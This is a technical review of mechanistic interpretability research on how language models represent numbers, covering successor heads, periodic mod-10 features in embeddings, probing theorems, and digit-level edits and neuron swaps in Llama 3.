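Pythia-1.4B has 384 attention heads, and in a normal run the successor head's output is one contribution among many, so an edit could change the head's top answer without changing the model's. If the edited vector replaced the one for "fifth" in a sentence, other heads and MLP layers would also take it as input and might respond differently. Some would reinforce the edit, while others might bring back the old position from another word in the sentence, such as an earlier "fourth".

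The comparison is also limited to one sequence at a time. "Eighth" has to score higher than "sixth" and "ninth", but not higher than "8", "August" or a comma. This is a sensible way to test which position the head has received, but it doesn't show that the model would write "eighth", because the word would then have to score higher than everything else in the vocabulary.

### The head in ordinary text

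How much an edit to this head could matter depends on how much the model uses the head on real text. Gould and colleagues found that the Pythia-1.4B head was important in all 64 cases they tested on numbered lists, where the model has to produce the next item number. This task is close to the one they named the head for, and the result rules out the possibility that the head increments only when an experimenter feeds it a single token.

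In general text, succession accounts for only 38% of the total reduction in loss that comes from the head. The head also helps with acronyms, for example by supplying a letter from one of the words that the acronym stands for. Gould and colleagues call this interpretable polysemanticity, meaning that a single component does several distinct jobs, each of which a person can recognise.

The 38% figure means that the mod-10 features are relevant to only a minority of what the head contributes, because an edit from f5 to f7 has no obvious meaning when the head is completing an acronym. It also means that removing the whole head to study succession would remove its other functions. Editing the input features is more precise, which is a good reason to use vector arithmetic even though it works on only some sequences.

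### Successor heads in other models

Later studies have found successor heads in other models, and one tracked them through training. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* measured how often each head in GPT-2 promotes the next item. One head scored 87.37% on the numerals from 1 to 97 and 90.63% on number words, while the average over heads was about 3% for each. The same head had a copy score of 59% on numerals. Its successor and copy scores add up to more than 100%, so a head must be able to get credit for more than one of its top outputs at once. Gould and colleagues used a stricter standard, which requires the successor to rank first.

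*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examines when successor heads form in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At many points in training, the researchers searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on a task, then scored the heads in that set for successor behavior. One task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, so any ending above 32 is correct. Successor heads contribute to this task, which fits their bias towards larger numbers. These heads appeared around when the models learned the task, after roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens.

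In Pythia-160M, the main successor head was in the sixth layer for most of training, but it lost the behavior towards the end. A head in the last layer became more successor-like at the same time, and the model's accuracy stayed stable. A successor head is therefore better understood as a role that different heads can fill than as a fixed part of the model. An edit designed for one head at one checkpoint may have no effect at a later one, even if the model performs the task just as well. It is unknown whether the ten features persist through such a change. Checking this would be a good test of whether they belong to the model or only to one head's input.

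Xu made the most direct recent comparison across models in June 2026, giving three models lists of five items and asking for the sixth. The 118 lists covered days, months, ordinals and the numbers from 1 to 99. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are conventional, or dense, models. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token, because it sends the token to a few of its many expert subnetworks. All three models got between 76% and 81% of the answers right. Only the day and month lists could wrap around to the start, so 94 of the 118 must be number lists, and we can learn little about weekdays from the averages.

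Xu looked for attention heads that, at the last item shown, attend to that item much more than to the others, and took the five strongest candidates in each model. The top candidates in OLMo and OLMoE put 98% and 95% of their attention on that item, but Pythia's put only 7% there and 91% on the item before. Xu then replaced the outputs of all five heads with their averages. As a control, he did the same to five random heads from the same layers, in ten separate draws.

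| Model | Accuracy before | Change without the five selected heads | Change without five random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38.1 points | −21.0 ± 29.5 points |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −80.5 points | −57.5 ± 18.1 points |
| OLMoE | 76.3% | −1.7 points | −21.3 ± 31.7 points |

Removing the selected heads in OLMo took accuracy to zero, but this result isn't decisive because all five were in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads severely reduces accuracy (last column). For Pythia, the random draws ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73, so removing at least one random set reduced accuracy far more than removing the selected set. In OLMoE, removing the selected heads had less effect than removing random ones.

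Removing the heads that attend to the previous token had a clearer effect, lowering accuracy by 28.0 points in Pythia and 57.6 points in OLMoE. Xu considers the OLMoE figure more reliable than the figures for the selected heads because the previous-token heads are not concentrated in the first layer. These heads may help the model recognise an ascending list, or they may carry forward the items themselves, but the ablation doesn't distinguish between the two.

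This does not count as a failure to find successor heads in OLMoE, because Xu selected heads without measuring what they write. The successor score that Gould and colleagues use does measure that, but it leaves attention out. The two methods can easily pick different heads, because a head can increment a token without giving it most of its attention, as the weekday head in GPT-2 small did.

OLMo's candidate heads cannot be the kind that Gould and colleagues described. They are in the first layer, so they read token embeddings before the first MLP has processed them, whereas the successor path starts from that MLP's output. The difference matters because Ameisen and Batson saw the representation of sequence items change sharply between the embedding and the first MLP's output.

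Xu's control draws also illustrate a more general problem with removing heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of setting a head's output to zero. The correct way zeroes the output before a final matrix mixes the outputs of all the heads in the layer. A common shortcut zeroes a slice of the mixed vector, which removes a little of every head's output. On a copying task, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the methods shared none of their five most important heads. The recommended safeguards are a score that can register partial effects, matched control heads, and test data that wasn't used to select the heads.

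By these standards, Xu's experiments give good evidence that OLMoE needs its previous-token heads to continue a list, and weak evidence about the heads he selected as successor candidates. They add no evidence about the mod-10 edit, because Xu did not examine which features in the residual stream carry an item's position, and did not remove or exchange f0 to f9 in any of the three models.

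## Why number tokens acquire periodic structure, and when it can be read out

Pythia-1.4B learned its mod-10 features from predicting text, with no explicit signal that numbers such as 32 and 172 are related. The embedding matrix is the simplest place to study how these features arise, because no attention head or MLP has yet changed its vectors. Fu and colleagues compared the number embeddings of many existing models, then trained their own, changing the data, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer one at a time. They found a periodic pattern in the embeddings of almost every system trained on text, but a linear probe could use that pattern to read the last digit in only some of them.

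### Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10

Let e(n) be the embedding of the number n, for the N numbers from 0 to N − 1. The Fourier transform at frequency ν is

F(ν) = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn)

The exponential is a point that moves around a circle, covering a fraction ν of a full turn each time n increases by 1. If a coordinate of the embedding rises and falls at the same rate, the terms of the sum line up and the total is large. Otherwise the terms point in different directions and mostly cancel. The squared length of F(ν) is the power at that frequency, and a spike is a frequency with much more power than its neighbours. A spike at ν = 0.1 means a component of the embeddings repeats every ten numbers.

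Fu and colleagues found the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in language models ranging from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, including non-transformer models such as Mamba and xLSTM. They also found them in two older sets of word vectors, GloVe and FastText. The spikes remained when they replaced each embedding with a single value, the token's frequency in the training text, so a spike can appear without any model.

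The spikes in token frequency come from how people use numbers. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) counted 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found that round numbers are more common than others of similar size. *The compositional nature of number concepts* (Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2025) measured how often books in six languages use each number from 1 to 99. In English, after allowing for size, divisibility by 10 raised the logarithm of a number's frequency by 1.13, divisibility by 5 by 0.40, by 3 by 0.13 and by 2 by 0.12. Divisibility by 7 had no effect.

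A surplus of numbers ending in 0 is enough to produce all three spikes, because the waves that make up the indicator for "ends in 0" include all three periods.

### How a strong spike can hide the digit

To test whether embeddings reveal n mod T, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe with T classes and scored it with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0 is chance and 100% is perfect. With ten digits, a κ of 80% corresponds to an accuracy of 82%.

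Their theorem relates these scores to the spectrum. Sort the numbers into T classes by residue and average the embeddings in each class. Let Φ_T be the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, and so on up to (T − 1)/T. Then the mean squared distance between the class averages and the overall average is exactly Φ_T/N. Power at these frequencies therefore measures how far apart the class averages are, but it does not depend on how widely the numbers within a class are scattered. The theorem has two parts:

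- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can classify n mod T above chance.
- For any T of at least 2, any C > 0 and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C on which no linear classifier with T classes has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

The first part is slightly too strong as worded. Suppose 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the one-dimensional embeddings −1, 0, 1 and 0. The even and odd numbers both average 0, so Φ₂ is 0, but the rule "even if above 0.5, otherwise odd" gets three of the four right. The statement does hold for logistic regression, the type of probe Fu and colleagues used. When the class averages coincide, its training loss is lowest with all weights at zero, so it does no better than chance.

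For the second part, they write each number as n = mT + r, where r is the residue and m counts the complete blocks of T below n, and set

e(n) = Ar + Bm

Take T = 5, the numbers 0 to 24, and A = 1. The table gives the embeddings for two values of B.

| Numbers | B = 0.1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 to 9 | 0.1, 1.1, 2.1, 3.1, 4.1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 10 to 14 | 0.2, 1.2, 2.2, 3.2, 4.2 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
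| 15 to 19 | 0.3, 1.3, 2.3, 3.3, 4.3 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| 20 to 24 | 0.4, 1.4, 2.4, 3.4, 4.4 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 |

With B = 0.1, the numbers with residue 2 all have embeddings between 2 and 2.4, no other number's embedding is in that range, and a linear classifier can label all 25 numbers correctly. With B = 2, the numbers 4, 7 and 10 all have the embedding 4, although their residues are 4, 2 and 0. A linear classifier with five classes can divide the line into at most five intervals, each with one label. Here it can label at most 9 of the 25 numbers correctly, or 36%.

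The two cases have the same power at period 5. Changing B moves all five class averages by the same amount, so the distances between them don't change and Φ₅ is 50 in both cases. With B = 2, the power at frequency 1/5 is 18.1, compared with 4.3 and 2.1 at the frequencies on either side. A researcher who saw this clear spike might wrongly conclude that the residue was easy to read.

In the proof, B is larger than (T − 1)A, so the blocks no longer overlap and the residues run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1 and so on along the line. Within a stretch, any single label is right for one number in each complete cycle, and the cuts between stretches can add at most T − 1 correct answers. For 1,000 numbers and T = 10, this limits accuracy to 10.9%. The theorem concerns the amount of power at a frequency, not whether it exceeds the power at nearby frequencies. With B = 10 in the small example, the power at 1/5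 is still 18.1, but the neighbouring frequencies have 108 and 53, so a plot would show a dip at 1/5.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a model can put the last digit along some directions and a number's size along others. How well a linear probe can separate the classes depends on the ratio of the variance between classes to the variance within them, along the direction where this ratio is highest. Fu and colleagues prove that, for a given Φ_T, their upper and lower bounds on this ratio differ by a factor of (T − 1) times the condition number of the within-class scatter (the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest). The power spectrum sums over all coordinates, so it contains no information about these directions.

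### Architecture and optimizer

Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using the Llama 3 tokenizer. They compared a transformer with two recent recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, and with an LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997. They also compared two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, which turn gradients into weight updates in different ways.

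| Model | κ for mod 10 with Muon | κ for mod 10 with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | not trained | near 0 |

Which optimizer is better depends on the architecture, but the choice hardly affects the spectra. The LSTM is the real counterpart of the constructed example. It has more power at the period-10 frequencies than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class variance is about a hundred times smaller.

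The LSTM is also smaller than the others, at 232 million parameters, but size is probably not why it fails, since cutting it from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which give it something like a transformer's residual stream, raised κ to 85% for mod 2 and 39% for mod 10. It also reduced the condition number from 8,569 to 1,048. Recurrence is evidently not the obstacle, because Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent too.

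The transformer's scores with Muon were 96.1% for mod 2, 63.5% for mod 5 and 85.4% for mod 10. Mod 5 can be harder than mod 10, even though the last digit determines the remainder after division by 5, because a mod-5 probe has to put digits such as 2 and 7 in the same class, and these are on opposite sides of the period-10 circle. The class averages for mod 5 differ only in the components with periods 5 and 5/2, so a model can separate the ten digits well and still score lower on the five pairs of digits that share a remainder.

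### What the text contributes

Fu and colleagues tested what in the text makes the digits readable by changing the training data, or how much of it the model could use at once, while keeping the transformer and the Muon optimizer fixed.

| Change | What it removes | κ for mod 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | Some interaction between numbers | 77.2% |
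| Windows of 64 tokens | Context beyond 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | Most interaction between numbers | 53.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | Context beyond 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | Context beyond 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| 1 number per segment | All interaction between numbers | 45.0% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | All but one neighbouring token | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | The link between numbers and their text | 28.8% |
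| Numbers drawn at random | Everything except overall frequency | About 0 |

The spikes remained after every change. When the numbers are random, number tokens differ only in how often they occur. Frequency falls steeply as numbers get larger and rises at round numbers, but it does little to distinguish digits such as 3 and 7. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the token frequencies, so its embeddings may contain little else about numbers.

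The remaining rows indicate that the model uses several sources of information. A model trained on data in which no two numbers appear together still reaches a κ of 45.0%, so the words around a number carry a good deal of information about its last digit. The swapped data, which keep realistic sequences of numbers but put them in the wrong documents, give a κ of only 28.8%. With both sources, the model reaches 85.4%.

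Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of these models on addition with 6-digit and 9-digit numbers. The one trained on ordinary text learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers. This fits the idea that readable digits help with arithmetic, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because training on random numbers would also have kept the second model from learning anything else about how people use numbers.

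Large pretrained models have much cleaner embeddings. In eight of them, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, κ was at least 98% for mod 2, mod 5 and mod 10. Mod 7 stayed near chance in all but DeepSeek-V3, which reached 84.4%. Mod 3 was near chance in GPT-2 but 99.8% in Llama-3-8B, so periods that do not divide 10 can also become readable.

### Learning from addition alone

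Training on addition alone can also produce readable digits. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on sums, with a tokenizer that gives each number up to 999 its own token. When the numbers had up to nine digits, and so up to three tokens, κ was nearly perfect for mod 2, 5 and 10 with both optimizers. When every number and sum fitted into one token, κ stayed near chance, the spectra varied with the optimizer and random seed, and AdamW learned to add unseen pairs with one seed but not the other.

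Their explanation is that splitting a number into tokens turns addition into a modular problem. In a long sum, each output token is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

where a and b are the matching three-digit chunks. A model that outputs c has to wrap around at 1,000, and periods that divide 1,000 help with that. If no sum exceeds 999, nothing ever wraps around, and the training data would look the same if the rule were addition mod 1,111.

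Two further experiments support this. On 6-digit addition, a model whose tokenizer split numbers into three-digit chunks developed the usual spikes and readable residues, but one whose tokenizer gave most numbers a single token developed neither. Changing the base also changed the periods. With base 15, residues mod 3, 5 and 15 were readable, while with base 16 no residues were readable. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from splitting a problem into parts with no common factor, such as 2 and 5 for base 10. Base 16 can't be split this way. This conjecture doesn't explain why the base-16 model did not at least learn to tell odd from even.

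In these experiments, the tokenizer changes both how the model reads numbers and how it writes them. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated these effects by training small four-layer transformers on 3-digit addition with every combination of digit and whole-number tokens for input and output. Models that wrote the answer digit by digit, starting with the units, learned quickly and reliably with either input format, while models that wrote it as one token did not. The input format still mattered somewhat. Among the best checkpoints with whole-number answers, average accuracy was 98.9% with digit input and 85.3% with whole-number input.

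Baeumel and colleagues also probed the models at the equals sign. When the models wrote answers digit by digit, only the units digit was readable there, and results for the other two digits stayed near chance. When the models wrote the whole number at once, all three digits were readable by the last layer. This need not conflict with the failure of single-token addition in Fu and colleagues' experiments, because the two studies probed different vectors. Fu and colleagues looked for a number's last digit in that number's embedding, while Baeumel and colleagues looked for the answer's digits in the model's state just before it wrote the answer.

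### Recovering the whole number

If embeddings contain waves with many different periods, a probe should be able to combine them to recover the exact number, not just its last digit. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tested this on Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. An ordinary classifier with 1,000 classes is no use here. There is only one embedding for "42", so if 42 is held out for testing, the classifier has no example from which to learn that class. Their sinusoidal probe instead gives each candidate number i the score

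score(i) = (W_out · s_i) · (W_in · x)

where x is the embedding and s_i is a fixed list of sines and cosines computed from i. The probe learns the two matrices from the training numbers, and because s_42 follows from the formula, it can recognise 42 without having seen it.

Kadlčík and colleagues' probe recovered held-out numbers with near-perfect accuracy in almost every model and outperformed probes based on a straight line, a logarithm or binary digits. Its accuracy fell to zero when they shuffled the embeddings or replaced them with random vectors, so the probe was not supplying the structure.

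OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings show little regular wave structure, and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic therefore doesn't require sinusoidal input embeddings. OLMo 2 32B may build a periodic code in later layers or use a different code.

In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted these four embeddings until the probe read them correctly. The error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This is encouraging evidence that the model uses the pattern, but it comes from four tokens in one model.

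Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared these patterns across eight models from the same three families. The 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings were the same in all eight. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number for which all the models agreed perfectly, but this much overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence. They excluded models above 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, so the comparison does not cover OLMo 2 32B.

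They also built a stricter probe, in which each feature has to be a single sine wave, and applied it to hidden states from real sentences about subjects such as cooking and medicine. Its accuracy was above 80% at most layers, with most of the exceptions in the first and last. Probes trained on real sentences also worked on bare arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on real sentences, so findings from the many studies that use only artificial prompts may not hold for real text.

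Štefánik and colleagues also took multiplication and division problems that a model had got wrong and moved its hidden state towards a vector that the probe decodes as the right answer. With the strength of the edit tuned for each layer, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. Because the edit supplies the right answer, the result shows that later layers can use the sinusoidal code, but not that a faulty code caused the errors.

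*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gives another reason to distinguish whether a probe can read a feature from whether the model uses it. In the second half of the network, probes read the last digit of a count from the hidden states with 61% to 85% accuracy in recent open models from the Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.6 families, compared with at most 22% for shuffled labels. But in Gemma and Muse Glimmer, no edit to the digit code at the layer where it was strongest changed the answer. The paper classes the periodic and digit features as correlates rather than causes, except for one digit subspace in Gemma.

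A successful probe may have found features that are not specific to its target. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,620 candidate cases were decodable in arithmetic tasks, but that the subspaces for most pairs of concepts overlapped more than chance would predict. One reason is that related quantities depend on the same digits.

### Circles from word co-occurrence

The experiments on altered text show that co-occurrence matters, but they don't explain why it produces circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derive an explanation for word embeddings in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). Methods such as word2vec learn from a table that records, for each pair of words, whether they appear near each other more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The coordinates these methods learn are approximately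 the table's leading eigenvectors (patterns that multiplying by the table only rescales), each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

The important assumption is a symmetry: how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. A small example with four seasons shows what follows. Suppose the table has 1.0 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both have the eigenvalue 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. Used as coordinates, they put the seasons at

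winter (0.67, 0), spring (0, 0.67), summer (−0.67, 0), autumn (0, −0.67)

which is a circle. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of only 0.3, so it adds a weaker wave with a period of two seasons. The constant pattern has the largest eigenvalue, 1.9, but it is the same for every season and cannot distinguish them.

The same holds for a cycle of any length. If the entries depend only on distance around the cycle, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines, and if co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the lowest-frequency waves are the strongest. Years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts that they form an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found both circles and rippled open curves in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model.

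The circle of months survived even when every co-occurrence between months was erased. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which appears more often with December than with August, so the months can be ordered by their co-occurrence with such words. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

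In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found the same circle of months in a network that compresses lists of words that appear together in Wikipedia text. When the network has few dimensions, related words share directions to save space, so "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". With enough dimensions, each month gets its own direction and the circle disappears. Prieto and colleagues distinguish such circles from those in models trained on modular addition, where the inputs are uncorrelated and the calculation requires sine and cosine. This distinction resembles the two routes that Fu and colleagues describe, one through text and one through addition.

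It is less clear how much of the last-digit structure the symmetry explains. Karkada and colleagues treat numbers as an open line, and smooth co-occurrence along a line gives slow waves, not a period of 10. In Gemma 2 2B, years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar vectors, but Karkada and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which splits years into digits. Their mathematics could produce a period of 10 if numbers ten apart appeared together more often than numbers nine apart, as they would in lists like "20, 30, 40". But such lists favour round numbers, which breaks the symmetry.

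Pairwise co-occurrence also seems to be only part of the explanation. Fu and colleagues used the same 10 billion tokens to train word2vec and a second method that also learns only from pairs of nearby words. Their κ for mod 10 was 29.3% and 27.1%, about a third of the transformer's 85.4%.

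## Changing one digit of a number in Llama 3

The Pythia edits changed only the last digit of a number, and Gould and colleagues measured their effect on a single attention head. Llama 3 is a harder case because one vector represents all three digits of a token such as "375". Since 2024, researchers have tried to change the hundreds, tens or units digit separately while running the whole model, first for a number in the prompt and then for the answer to a sum.

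### Errors that miss by a digit

Levy and Geva first looked at the mistakes Llama 3 8B makes in long sums. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the units digit. GPT-4o showed the same pattern in sums of 15 numbers, which were long enough to cause mistakes.

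Errors that are multiples of 10 rule out the model storing each number only as a slightly noisy quantity on a line. If it did, its errors should cluster around the right answer, and 834 should be the most typical mistake. The model could still combine an approximate total with an exact last digit, since that would also produce errors of 10, 20 or 110. But an error of 110 usually changes two digits, so the large share of answers with only one wrong digit favours the model representing each digit separately.

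Levy and Geva found similar evidence in a second task. They asked the model which number was larger in pairs below 1,000 that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong for 6% of the pairs that differed in the units digit, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. The model did worst on pairs that differed in the hundreds digit, which should be the easiest to compare if numbers are represented on a number line.

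### A circle for each digit

To look for the digits inside the model, Levy and Geva fed it the numbers from 1 to 2,000, one at a time, and saved the vector at each number's last token in every layer. They did this for Llama 3 8B and for Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit. They then trained a circular probe for every digit place, using 1,800 numbers for training and 200 for testing. If x_i is the i-th digit of x in base b, the probe P_i is the matrix with two rows that minimises

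Σ ‖ P_i·h(x) − ( cos(2πx_i/b), sin(2πx_i/b) ) ‖²

where h(x) is the saved vector and the sum covers the training numbers. The angle of the probe's output then gives the digit, with 360°/b for each step.

Each probe gives the digit in one place, and together these digits form a number. Levy and Geva count the number as correct only if every digit is right. The table shows the accuracy for some of the bases they tried, averaged over the layers from the third onwards.

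| Base | Digits in 1,999 | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The fairest comparison is between bases 9, 10 and 11, because numbers have about the same length in all three. Base 2 is at a disadvantage because 85% accuracy per digit would mean only about 17% accuracy on a whole eleven-digit number. The Llama 3 result is more surprising than the Mistral one, because Llama 3 does not give each digit its own token. In Mistral's best layer, the base-10 probes correctly decoded all 200 test numbers.

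The probes also worked on some number words, although Levy and Geva had trained them only on numerals. For the words from "zero" to "fifty", accuracy in Llama 3 peaked in layer 14, where the probes were correct on 35 of the 51 words (68.6%).

In base 2,000, which treats the whole number as one digit, the probe was right less than 1% of the time. This is weak evidence that the vector lacks the number's value. With 2,000 positions on a circle, neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart, compared with 36° for ten digits, so a little noise can make the probe wrong. Kadlčík and colleagues later recovered whole numbers almost perfectly from embeddings with a probe that combines many periods, and Štefánik and colleagues did nearly as well in most hidden layers. The vector therefore does contain the number's value, but a single circle with 2,000 positions is a poor way to read it.

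Levy and Geva suggest that storing digits separately makes calculations more robust. If a model stores 120 as a quantity and an operation adds 1% noise, the result may be 121. The same relative error in a single digit is too small to turn it into another digit, and later layers could remove the error by moving the representation back to the nearest digit.

### The flip that should add 5

Probing only decodes the digits, so Levy and Geva also edited the circles that represent them. On a circle with ten positions, the point opposite any digit is the digit 5 steps away, so reversing the vector within the circle's plane should add 5 to the digit, dropping any carry. The same operation applies to all ten digits, so unlike the edit from f5 to f7 in Pythia, it doesn't require knowing the starting digit.

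They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =", to which it normally answers with the number itself, and edited the vector for 375 in layer 3. By then the probes can read the digits, and Levy and Geva expected that little information would have moved on to the position where the model produces its answer. If p₁ and p₂ are the probe's two directions, at right angles and with length 1, the basic edit is

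h′ = h − 2·[ (h·p₁)·p₁ + (h·p₂)·p₂ ]

Subtracting the bracketed term once removes the digit, and subtracting it again replaces the digit with its opposite. Levy and Geva also scaled the projection by 19, which they found by binary search to be the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number.

They made one edit per digit place for every number from 0 to 999. An edit counted as an exact success if the chosen digit changed by 5 and the other two stayed the same. They also counted answers as close if they were within 1 of the target for the units digit, 10 for the tens digit, or 100 for the hundreds digit. A random number would often be close when the hundreds digit was edited. The last column gives the share of random numbers below 1,000 that would count as close.

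| Edited digit | Target for 375 | Exact | Close | Close by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 875 | 15% | 47% | 19% |
| Tens | 325 | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Units | 370 | 15% | 50% | 0.3% |

Replacing the number with a random one would give the exact target 0.1% of the time. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu et al., 2025) had changed a model's output by adding vectors for a number's size. Levy and Geva also tried an edit adapted from this method, which moves the number along a straight number line, and it reached the exact target in less than 1% of cases.

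The circles clearly affect the answer. The best evidence comes from the units digit, where the close rate was more than a hundred times chance. But the exact edit failed at least 85% of the time for every digit. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also represent the number in other ways, or that some information leaves the token before layer 3.

The factor of 19 moves the edited point far outside the circle that ordinary numbers occupy. Part of that factor may compensate for the difference between the directions that detect a digit and those that store it. Even so, an edit this large gives good evidence that later layers respond to these directions, but weaker evidence that the component determines the digit at its normal size.

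The many near misses may have a further explanation, which Levy and Geva do not propose. Adding 5 turns each Fourier component of a digit by a different amount:

| Period | Turn for +5 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180° | Changes sign |
| 5 | 360° | Stays the same |
| 10/3 | 540° | Changes sign |
| 5/2 | 720° | Stays the same |
| 2 | 900° | Changes sign |

The probe's plane contains only the period-10 component. If the model also has a period-2 component for the units digit, which records whether the number is odd or even, the flip doesn't change it. In that case, the edited vector for 375 has a period-10 component that indicates a units digit of 0 and a period-2 component that still indicates an odd number.

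The identity for "ends in r" suggests what reversing only period 10 might do when the aim is to change a 5 to a 0. With periods 10, 5 and 2 at the strengths they have in that formula, the intended digit 0 scores 0.40, the original 5 scores 0.20, and 1 and 9 each score 0.42. The digits 1 and 9 score slightly higher than 0 because they are odd, like the original 5.

With a factor of 19, however, the period-10 component should easily outweigh the parity component in this simple sum, so the explanation works only if later layers use parity separately. Ordinary imprecision could also produce near misses, since an angle that is off by 30° lands on the wrong digit. Reversing the period-2 component along with the circle would test whether parity is the obstacle. If it is, many of the near misses should become exact.

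### Separate neurons for each digit place

Levy and Geva changed a number that the model reads. Changing the model's answer requires intervening where the model computes it. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in that computation that handle a single digit place.

Baeumel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 1,000 additions such as 347 + 231 = 578, chosen so that no place produces a carry. For the units place, they grouped the problems by their pair of units digits, which is 7 + 1 in this example. They then computed a Fisher score for each MLP neuron, which is high if the neuron's activation is similar within a group and differs between groups. The neurons that scored above a threshold formed the units set, and the same procedure gave a tens set and a hundreds set. They intervened only from layer 15 or 16 through layer 24, because attention brings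 the numbers to the last position in layers 15 and 16.

The three sets are largely distinct, and together they contain, on average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer. The claim is therefore about a division of labour across much of the network.

To test the sets, Baeumel and colleagues ran the model on two problems and copied the activations of one set from the second run into the first. For example, if the first problem is 347 + 231 = 578 and the second is 261 + 512 = 773, copying only the units set should change the first answer from 578 to 573. The table shows how often the model's answer changed as intended in 200 such pairs.

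| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These results use the best of seven thresholds in each case, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. For Llama 3 8B, the model that Levy and Geva edited, they are still higher than the exact rates for the flip in every digit place. This method also has the advantage of needing no scaling factor, because every copied activation comes from a real run of the model.

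When Baeumel and colleagues copied the units set in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points on average. The intended answer gained 31 of these points, and the answer with both the tens and the units digit from the second problem gained 11. About 30 went to numbers that are not a mixture of the two answers. The swap is therefore fairly selective about which digit it changes, but it also disrupts the calculation. In Llama 3 70B, the original answer lost only 37 points and the intended one gained 23, so failed swaps there more often left the answer unchanged.

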